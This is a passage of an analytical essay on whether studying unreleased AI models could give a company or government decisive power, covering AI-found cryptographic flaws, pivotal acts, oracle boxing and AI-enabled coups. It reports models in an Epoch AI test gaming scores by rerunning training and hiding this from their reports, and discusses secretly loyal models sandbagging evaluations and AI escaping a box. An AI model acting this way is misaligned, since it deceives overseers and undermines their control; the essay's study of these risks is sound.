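No public source reports that anyone used the findings to read messages, steal money or trade on the news. We can only infer what a different holder could have done, and the answer depends on whether the discoveries break the affected methods or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them. Johnson points out that the companies and the government haven't disclosed which. If the discoveries only weaken the assumptions, even a ruthless holder might have had no way to use them in an attack.

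If a discovery did lead to a practical attack, its holder would still need a great deal of encrypted data worth reading, and probably a lot of computing power. An AI company has the computers but doesn't normally intercept other people's communications, whereas an intelligence agency does. When the companies reported their findings to the US government, they informed people who can organise a national defence, but also the NSA, which is better placed than the companies to use the findings for spying.

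The NSA may already have known about these weaknesses. It kept differential cryptanalysis secret for years, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether it knew. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which suggests that at least the British agency had not known.

Someone who alone knew of the weaknesses could also have bet on how the market would react, as Whitney could have with the cotton gin. They would not have needed a working attack, but they would have had to guess when the government would make a public statement.

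### The dispute over who may look

The discoveries started an argument about who should control this research. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA was considering three restrictions. These would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who did sensitive code-breaking work, limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI, and give the NSA a first look at any significant findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter.

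Reuters also reported that, at the NSA's request, Anthropic had paused such research since October, Google had nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If Anthropic did pause because of its discovery, it had the finding at least a month before the public warning, but this is a guess because the companies have kept the dates secret.

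*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts said research controls would hurt national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the fact that they made their discoveries separately supports her argument.

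By the same argument, if other laboratories will soon find the weaknesses, withholding the methods can only give defenders more time. A few extra months may still be worth having if defenders use them to upgrade. A pause on new research is harder to justify this way, because it would also delay the discovery of weaknesses that defenders don't yet know about, and it wouldn't bind laboratories in other countries.

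Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government before speaking publicly, and they could at least argue for moving quickly. The reported plan would change who holds this kind of knowledge by giving the NSA the right to see each significant finding before other governments, academic cryptographers and the companies whose products depended on the weak method. Only the NSA and the laboratory that made the discovery would then have the knowledge, for as long as the rules allowed.

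## Could exclusive insight become a decisive advantage without deployment?

For part of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held some of the most sensitive knowledge that models had produced. As far as outsiders know, it gave them a head start on their own repairs and little else. Using an insight to dominate the world would take far more work. Under a study-only strategy, people would have to do that work themselves, because the model never acts.

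### The steps between an insight and power

An insight leads to a decisive advantage only if several things happen in turn. People have to understand it well enough to trust it. Engineers have to turn it into something that works outside a laboratory. Someone then has to make enough of it and use it against opponents, who must fail to respond in time.

If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would work about a third of the time. It would also have to be quick enough:

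time to understand + engineer + produce + use < time until rivals can respond.

Rivals can respond without knowing the secret. They may see what the holder is building and find a defence, or attack first.

Suppose that researchers in one country study a model trained on ocean measurements and discover a faint trace that submarines leave in the water. Several countries hide nuclear missiles in submarines so that they can retaliate even after a surprise attack, and a country that could find all of those submarines might threaten the others without fearing retaliation. The country's physicists could confirm the discovery within months by looking for their own navy's submarines. But the plan could still fail, even if the secret never got out. Engineers would have to build a sensor that works in a storm, and factories would have to make enough sensors to cover whole oceans. The navy would have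 to destroy every submarine at nearly the same time, along with any missiles on land. Meanwhile, rivals would see the new satellites or buoys and could put more missiles on trucks.

A government can act on some strategic insights with little engineering or production. For example, it might learn from a model which members of a rival alliance would stay out of a war. It would need an army to use this knowledge, but no new weapon. But it couldn't fully test the prediction without starting the war. In July 1914 Germany's chancellor hoped that Britain would stay neutral, but Britain joined the war in August. A model might have predicted better, but a government that stakes its survival on one forecast needs to be nearly certain. Alliance members that had planned to stay out may also change their minds once the fighting starts.

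A capability insight might be a training method that gets the same results with a tenth of the computing. A developer could test it on small models within days and then use it on chips it already owned. But the result would be a better model, which the developer could use only to extract more insights if it wasn't deployed. A capability insight therefore has to lead to a scientific or strategic insight before it gives anyone power over others, though it could make that insight come much sooner.

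The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Insight | Understanding | Engineering and production | What the holder needs to use it | How rivals could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to track submarines | Months | Years, at great cost | A navy, and a willingness to risk nuclear war | Spread missiles across other launchers |
| Which allies would not fight | Uncertain until tested | Almost none | An army or skilled diplomats | Behave differently |
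| Cheaper training | Days to months | Weeks to months, on existing chips | A way to turn better models into other insights | Buy more chips, or find the same method |

### How a small lead might become decisive

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), states flatly that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* replies that such arguments contain several premises that need separate examination, including the premise that some AI technology could give a modern superpower such an advantage.

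Bostrom made the case for that premise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his main example, a project needs a year to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its closest rival is six months behind. The project takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to finish. The rival is then still three months short of the crossover, so the same six-month lead now separates a superintelligence from a system that still depends on its human researchers.

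A six-month lead is not unusual. Bostrom compared six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered important, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites. The leader was ahead of its closest follower by between about one month and five years.

Most of Bostrom's argument concerns an AI that acts. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of his next chapter, lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An ability counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. People who only studied such an AI might learn strategies, ways to break into computers or designs for new technology. They would still have to act on what they learned at human speed, with human staff who might leave or leak information.

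People with exclusive insights wouldn't necessarily need their own army, though. Commenters in KatjaGrace's reading group debated the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. SteveG pointed out that European diseases had done much of the damage, and another commenter noted that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an ambitious AI would have local allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. People with exclusive insights could do the same. The difficulty would then be finding partners who wouldn't take the knowledge for themselves, rather than building weapons.

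Kokotajlo had also argued in 2019 that a decisive lead didn't require a sudden jump in ability. He imagined AI changing the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that at any time since that revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them. At that pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company can keep its discoveries secret more easily than a whole economy can.

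Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 90 ideas that its closest rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead. He concluded that a company responsible for only a small part of the general progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead through such a period, and that doing so would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

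How fast the lead shrinks depends on where new ideas come from. If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead, but its lead in ideas would grow. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and move further apart as they accelerate. If 90% of the leader's new ideas came from public research, its rivals would get those ideas too. He still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. So secrecy matters most when research is already concentrated in a few places, as frontier AI research is.

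### Do capability insights compound?

The argument is strongest if each capability insight speeds up the search for the next. Suppose the first insight takes six months to find and each one makes the search 20% faster. The second then takes five months and the third a little over four. Suppose also that a rival starts six months later and works in the same way. After 30 months the leader has nine insights and the rival has six. After 35 months the leader has 19 and the rival has eight.

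If the first insight took six months and each insight made research 20% faster, the leader would have infinitely many by month 36, so the speedup has to fail at some point. If each new insight were also 20% harder to find than the last, every insight would take six months. If each were 30% harder, research would gradually slow down. The leader's advantage therefore depends on whether its tools improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. It also depends on whether people or models do the searching, because models might speed up by 20% with each insight, while people don't.

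*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do such research by themselves. The test used a recent invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model improves late in its training by learning from its own mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the SDPO paper. It gave each one 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one by thinking of ideas, programming them, running experiments and interpreting the results.

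On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for this and excluding improvements outside the task. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying published methods, which makes it nearly worthless as an exclusive insight because rivals can read the same literature.

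Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its repeats out of its report entirely. A developer that relied on such reports would have to check everything, which would take up the time of the people the models were supposed to replace.

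By the time Owen and Bye published the results in October 2026, the companies had released newer models, probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper, and it still did worse than the original researchers. The models struggled both to think of a good idea and to carry one out.

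Other tests had similar results. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar competition, and none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

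This evidence counts against the claim that models can already compound capability insights without people. It is weaker evidence about the leading developers, because Owen and Bye tested one invention with public models and a modest budget. The same companies' unreleased models were solving famous mathematical problems that autumn. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but testing a new training method requires training runs whose results vary by chance. Models might therefore become excellent mathematicians well before they become good AI researchers. A developer with better ways to test training methods could narrow that gap.

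People working with models may get some compounding even if models can't do it alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI linked the rise to its coding agents and more computing power. More experiments don't guarantee more discoveries, and tasks people still have to do could slow the rest of the research.

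Outsiders may not notice when compounding starts. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. After discarding attempts in which the model cheated, METR (2026) estimated 71 hours, with a range of 13 hours to more than five working years. It concluded from other evidence that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

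### Using an insight once

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction have proposed that a careful developer take some limited knowledge from its AI and use the resulting decisive advantage only to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. They call this a pivotal act. They argue that if the first developer with safe, very capable AI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build something unsafe.

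The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that no act is weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop every dangerous project. He also doubted that people could get around this by having an AI write a plan and checking it before they used it, because he thought any plan they could tell was safe wouldn't be powerful enough.

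That objection applies directly to a study-only strategy, in which people would carry out the model's plan themselves. A computer can check a proof, but not whether a plan to disable the world's AI chips would work, or what else it would destroy. Disabling the chips once would also not be enough, because factories would replace them within a few years. The holder would need to destroy the factories too, or watch them indefinitely.

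In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The developer would need staff who were willing to attack other companies, and those staff would probably distrust outsiders and eventually each other. If they obtained a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them. Other developers would learn of the plan from people who left, fear for their own safety and race harder.

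Critch also argued that the reasoning overlooked a developer's ability to show an alarming discovery to influential outsiders and help them write regulations. He agreed that humanity should have ways to shut down runaway AI, perhaps devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but thought AI developers were the wrong people to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he proposed that many countries and companies share the work, so that no single group would have to change the world by force.

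Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because Critch had left out the details. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. A commenter on Critch's earlier post wrote that people who favour pivotal acts mostly agree that governments would do the job better, but don't believe that anyone can persuade governments to do it.

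Extracted insights suit Critch's approach fairly well, because people can show them to a government without releasing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this with their cryptographic findings, and American and British agencies responded within months. But those findings threatened the governments' own secrets. A government that hopes to benefit from its AI industry may be much slower to act on evidence that the industry is dangerous.

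### Why inventors have rarely dominated

History gives several reasons to doubt that an insight could let its holder dominate the world. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed people who had designed nuclear weapons in American laboratories. The designers relied heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down. They had computer programs to predict how a design would behave, but needed years of experience to know when to trust them. Although British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to build its own. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, some of the knowledge needed to design them could be lost.

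An insight from a model might come without any tacit knowledge, since nobody has yet built the thing it describes. A capable model could coach engineers through the work, but it would be learning too, and a strict study-only strategy rules out asking it for help. The need for tacit knowledge can delay the holder's victory, but it can also prolong the holder's lead, because a thief who copies a document may not be able to use it, much as Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO when given the paper.

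Production raises a larger doubt. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied three industrial revolutions and found that national power had followed the spread of general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools and computers, more than their invention. Around 1900 Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, largely because it had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools throughout its industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to become the dominant economy. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses in many industries adopted computers more thoroughly.

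If Ding is right, a country that keeps its best insights inside one laboratory gives up most of their value. To spread a new method through an economy, it has to teach thousands of people, who can then leak it. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about companies in a guest section of KatjaGrace's post. A small group that keeps a technology to itself will usually improve it more slowly than the rest of the world does, so it normally earns more by selling it. He estimated in 2014 that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, and a team with $100 billion about 100 times more productive.

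Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In medicine and other dangerous fields, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and thought that people could limit AI's power even if its intelligence kept growing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in their newsletter of the same name as the paper, argues that even if agents become creative enough to do such research, progress may still have to wait for computing power and real-world experiments.

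Computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether intelligence reliably produces power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes his objection that our ancestors' brains grew much more before humans appeared than they did with the arrival of humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power.

Bostrom's side can answer that Ding measured economic leadership over decades, while a military advantage may need to last only long enough to win. The United States needed a handful of atomic bombs in 1945, and it could make them without spreading the know-how to most of its factories. Christiano's estimate also assumes that the holder has to outproduce the whole world. Diegocaleiro, a commenter, objected that controlling a much smaller part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller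 than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company would be to seize theirs. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

Slow adoption is also partly a choice. A hospital waits for trials because it doesn't want to hurt patients, but a holder planning an attack may not care who gets hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an aggressor that skips the safety rules still has to find out whether its weapon works. For example, it would need to test whether its sensors can detect submarines in a storm.

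These arguments are strongest for insights that take large industries to use. They also apply more to companies than to governments. A company would have to acquire soldiers and factories, or the support of people who control them, and the government would probably notice. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. A government that already has an army might need only one missing piece of knowledge, so the danger of an insight depends partly on who has it.

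### Would rivals strike first?

Rivals may try to stop a government even if it has everything else it needs for a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country came close to dominating the others with AI, the others would sabotage its project. They could begin by spying and secretly corrupting its training runs, then cut the power to its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. The paper argues that no country would try for dominance, because each would know that the others could do this. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

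Rivals would have strong reasons to act. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares them to a country that learns its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year. Such a country can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the enemy's programme. The leader also has a reason to act early, because it will lose its advantage if the rival catches up. Both sides might therefore attack before anyone is sure what the AI can do.

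MAIM works less well against a country that only studies its models. A large training run needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see them. After training, researchers can copy the weights to a much smaller facility and study them there. Bombing the original data centre would then come too late, and rivals might not know which insights to fear. They would have to rely on spies inside the project, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project.

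Supporters of sabotage can reply that one model is unlikely to reveal enough. A country seeking dominance would probably want to train a better model after each round of insights, giving rivals another chance to interfere each time. Capability insights could weaken this reply by making training possible with fewer chips. If a method cut the computing needed to train a new model by 90%, the next training run might fit into a facility that no one was watching.

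A promise never to deploy the model wouldn't reassure rivals either, since they couldn't check it, so a country that was only studying its models could still be attacked. A paper on international security that OpenAI published, based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, found deep uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, and the leaders' expectations were often incompatible. Sabotage requires governments to recognise when a rival is close to dominance, and people who disagree this much about the technology could easily act too soon or too late.

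### Insights that need no factory

The strongest objections to a decisive advantage concern the need for factories and training and the slow spread of technology. They are weaker when an insight can be used with almost no manufacturing, training or wider adoption. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking what materials each route to dominance requires, who could use it and how quickly. It notes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, while cyberweapons need only a computer. By that test, the insights that could matter most without deployment are forecasts, algorithms, methods of persuasion and knowledge of flaws in computer systems.

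Knowledge of a flaw is the kind of insight that can be used most directly. Someone who can exploit the flaw may reach thousands of targets at once, and one attack could damage an opponent's communications just when its leaders need them. But using a flaw widely also reveals it, and a country with working missiles can still retaliate after its power goes out. Flaws would help most if an army were ready to take advantage of the confusion.

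Forecasts need even less preparation, but chance limits their accuracy. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to do little better than trained teams of people at predicting elections and similar events. A holder with a reliable method could grow rich, but only while other people kept trading with them. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI trader that gained a large share of the world's wealth, and one replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting that happen.

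Methods of persuasion are different because the targets may not notice their use. A holder who learned how to change voters' or generals' minds could use other people's power without building any. The usual fear is of an AI that talks to millions of people and adapts to each one, which would require deployment. Under a study-only strategy, human speakers and writers would have to apply what they learned from the model. They would need access to the right audience and would compete with everyone else trying to persuade it. This might be enough to win a close election or sway a small group of officials, but it is hard to see how it could subdue several hostile countries.

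Running algorithms requires chips, which the largest developers already have. A much faster way to solve scheduling problems could help a government supply its army, and a better training method could help produce all the other kinds of insight. But to benefit fully from a better training method, its holder would want to use the resulting model in research, business and defence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains that if AI could do most jobs, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much AI it could run. A holder that kept its best models in isolation would give up that power, and the pressure to deploy them would grow with every improvement.

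## Does studying a model remove the risk of concentrated power or move it?

Studying a powerful model without deploying it removes some of the risk of concentrated power and moves the rest to the people who study it. They can't use the model to replace soldiers, officials or their own staff, which rules out the most direct ways AI could help someone take over a country. But they may still learn things nobody else knows, and outsiders can't try the model to see what it can do.

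### The people who question an oracle

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, deals mainly with how to control the oracle. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) concedes in half a sentence that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively, then asks whether it could talk or trick its way out of its box.

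One of Armstrong's arguments for building oracles shows why it matters so much who owns one. Libertarians, communists and nationalists would want different values in an AI that acts on its own, but they would all agree that an oracle is safe if it stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong concludes that a safe oracle is much easier to specify, because "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant". By the same reasoning, a perfectly safe oracle would answer a dictator as accurately as anyone else.

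Armstrong's proposed safeguards mostly guard against a dishonest oracle. They include checking a random sample of its answers, putting the same question to several oracles, and limiting replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". An honest oracle would satisfy all of these, and its owner could still use it to learn which generals would join a coup. The limit on replies would slow the owner down, but asking about 100 generals would take only 100 questions.

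Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and that the operator might have no legitimate claim to that power or might not use it for the common good.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a modern relative of the oracle that would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without having goals or taking actions. Having no goals would keep it from scheming against its users, but also from objecting if they used it to scheme against others. Bengio and colleagues suggested using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A developer could screen people's questions in the same way. That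 might stop a customer or a junior employee, but whoever controls the system can raise the level of risk it allows or turn the screening off.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

The fullest account of how people could misuse this kind of power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It considers AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. It relies mostly on arguments and invented scenarios, so it is more useful for comparing dangers than for estimating how likely they are. It identifies three risk factors.

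One risk of concentrated power comes from an AI workforce loyal to its leaders. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer face the possibility of refusal.

Another risk is that a chief executive could order a company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could do the same to its successors, and an army could eventually buy weapons that one of them controlled. Outside auditors might not detect the loyalty, especially if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

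The third is exclusive access, in which only a few executives or officials can use the most powerful abilities. This is broader than exclusive possession of one insight, because someone with access can keep asking for more insights.

Forethought notes that loyal workforces and secret loyalties are most dangerous when governments and armies deploy AI widely, but exclusive access is dangerous even without that. A study-only strategy therefore does much more to reduce the danger from the first two factors than from the third.

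| Risk factor | Strict study | Loose study | Full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | None, because people do the work | AI can replace advisers and analysts, but not soldiers or officials | AI can replace most of the people who might refuse an order |
| Secret loyalties | Little effect, unless AI tools do the reading | The model could give one person better answers than everyone else | Secretly loyal systems could act inside armies and governments |
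| Exclusive access | Remains, but only to what researchers can find | Remains, and one person may be able to ask questions in private | Shrinks if the public gets the same model, but remains if insiders keep a better one |

The exception under strict study matters because a language model that translates another model's internal activity could itself be secretly loyal to someone and leave the most valuable findings out of its reports to everyone else.

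Isolating a model does little to limit how much work it can do. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. Under loose study, all those copies could work on one person's questions. Under strict study, the pace depends on how fast people can read the models. Researchers have so far learned very little by reading models, so strict study would currently give a would-be ruler little they could use.

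Studying a model also gives up a safeguard that deployment can include. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse requests for help with coups and report them to independent outsiders. That training can't stop people from examining a model's weights. In loose study, where people question the model, the safeguard works only if they use a version that can still refuse, rather than a "helpful-only" one.

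Either form of study would close some of the routes to power that Forethought describes, such as secretly building a private army of robots, which would require AI that could run factories. Loose study would leave other routes open. If a country's army already relied on autonomous weapons, an isolated model could write a program to disable them, and a handful of people could launch the attack. The model could also advise on a coup carried out by human soldiers.

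Anyone who relied on such advice would have to trust the model. Armstrong describes experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out, although each would have earned $10 by refusing. Forethought suggests a coup planned with a deceptive AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

### Would human accomplices refuse?

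Under a study-only strategy, a would-be ruler still needs people, who can refuse orders that robots trained to obey would carry out. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and other senior officials tried to take power in Moscow. They formally controlled the army and the security services, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

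But people often do help others seize power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all without advanced AI. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation is a weak point because coups often succeed by making resistance seem hopeless. Someone who had learned from a model how to create that impression could win over soldiers who would otherwise refuse.

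A plotter could also use a model's predictions to choose accomplices, and the need for accomplices would then protect people less. Suppose a coup needs five commanders, each with a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, all five will agree about 17% of the time. If better predictions let the plotter choose commanders with a 95% chance, all five would agree about 77% of the time. Nobody has shown that a model can predict loyalty this well, and the plotter couldn't test a prediction without revealing the plan to the commander.

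The protection is weaker still when accomplices don't realise what they are joining. An elected leader can remove checks on their power gradually, through steps that each look lawful. Officials who would refuse to arrest a newspaper's editor might agree to audit its taxes. Forethought expects AI to be useful for finding legal loopholes and weakening institutions in ways a leader can plausibly deny. A leader can act on this kind of advice without robots, and the people who carry it out may see only their own part.

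Even so, I think the best argument for studying a model over deploying it in government or the army is that a leader would still need accomplices. Many people could refuse to help, and a leader who later lost the accomplices' support could still lose power. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce could replace even the allies who helped with the takeover.

### Who inside the company would notice?

Someone inside may notice what an executive is trying to learn before anyone outside can refuse to take part. Under strict study, interpretability researchers would probably see an insight first, because an executive without their skills couldn't extract it alone, but an executive with a login could ask the model directly under loose study.

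An abuse is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will do so is 87% with 100 people, 18% with ten, and 6% with three. A company that shares an insight with only a few people to prevent leaks therefore also reduces the chance that anyone will report its misuse.

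Senior people are also the hardest to restrict. Forethought warns that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to a model by arguing that monitoring hurts productivity or creates legal risk, and that a head of state could cite national security. It recommends recording how people use powerful models, reviewing the records later, and requiring more than one person's approval to use a version without safeguards. The reviewers would learn some of the insights, which would add witnesses but also people who could leak or misuse what they read.

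Such rules can help even if a determined leader could eventually remove them. Forethought expects that many people who might seize power would do so only if they happened to find themselves with the means. A rule that makes a chief executive ask two colleagues for permission gives one who is only tempted time to reconsider.

A promise that nobody will use a model offers less protection than it seems to. If the company keeps the weights and one person can bypass the access restrictions, that person becomes the only user. Forethought therefore treats secure safeguards as essential when a company bars everyone from using a model. In a war or a financial crisis, the holders could also decide within a day to use the model, running it on computers they already owned.

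Outsiders can't test a model that a company only studies, so they may not know what has changed. The company's leaders could understate the model's abilities, or a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in evaluations. People might then fail to prepare for a threat they didn't know was possible.

### What regulators can ask about unreleased models

Laws could require companies to share information with outsiders. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules handled models that companies use only internally.

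| Rules | Do they cover unreleased models? | What authorities can learn |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | Apparently, if a company puts a system into service for its own use | Mainly the company's general safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the law leaves "extensively" undefined when it refers to internal use | Confidential summaries of risk, and incident reports within 15 days |
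| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| A proposed federal law, AIREA | Regulators could enforce it only after external release | Code, data and weights, if regulators know which company to ask |

The European law exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. That exemption might fit a strict study-only strategy, in which researchers train a model only to study it. If so, a developer following that strategy could face less oversight than one that put its model to use. The developer's purpose could also change gradually as staff began to act on what they learned, with no clear point at which research ended.

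Kwon and Casper also point out that internal systems can change continuously. A public product usually has numbered versions, and each release is a natural time for regulators to check it again. Staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools whenever they like. California and New York ask for quarterly summaries, but neither law defines which changes require a new disclosure between reports.

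As Kwon and Casper describe them, all of these rules concern a model's risks and use. A company could probably comply without reporting what it had learned from a model, unless the discovery was evidence of a dangerous ability or arose from an incident. Outsiders might then learn of the discovery only from an employee who knew about it. California's law protects some employees who report problems, but New York's has no such protection.

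According to PPC Land, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also created a voluntary federal review of certain frontier models before release. A model that a company never plans to release would not trigger this review.

Other dangerous industries face closer supervision. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit their plans to regulators before testing a drug on people. In both cases the government can see what a company is doing before any product reaches the public.

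### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
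2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training, so it should apply to a model that a company never releases. But it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord morally binding, while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

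The companies later agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each promised to hire an outside auditor and form its internal team by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by then. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

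The controls Mascellino lists concern dangerous abilities and models that misbehave, for example by hacking into other systems. An executive who used a well-behaved model to plan a political takeover would not obviously violate any of them. Of the four layers, the board committee seems the most likely to notice such a plan, because its members are supposed to be independent of the executives and may be able to dismiss them.

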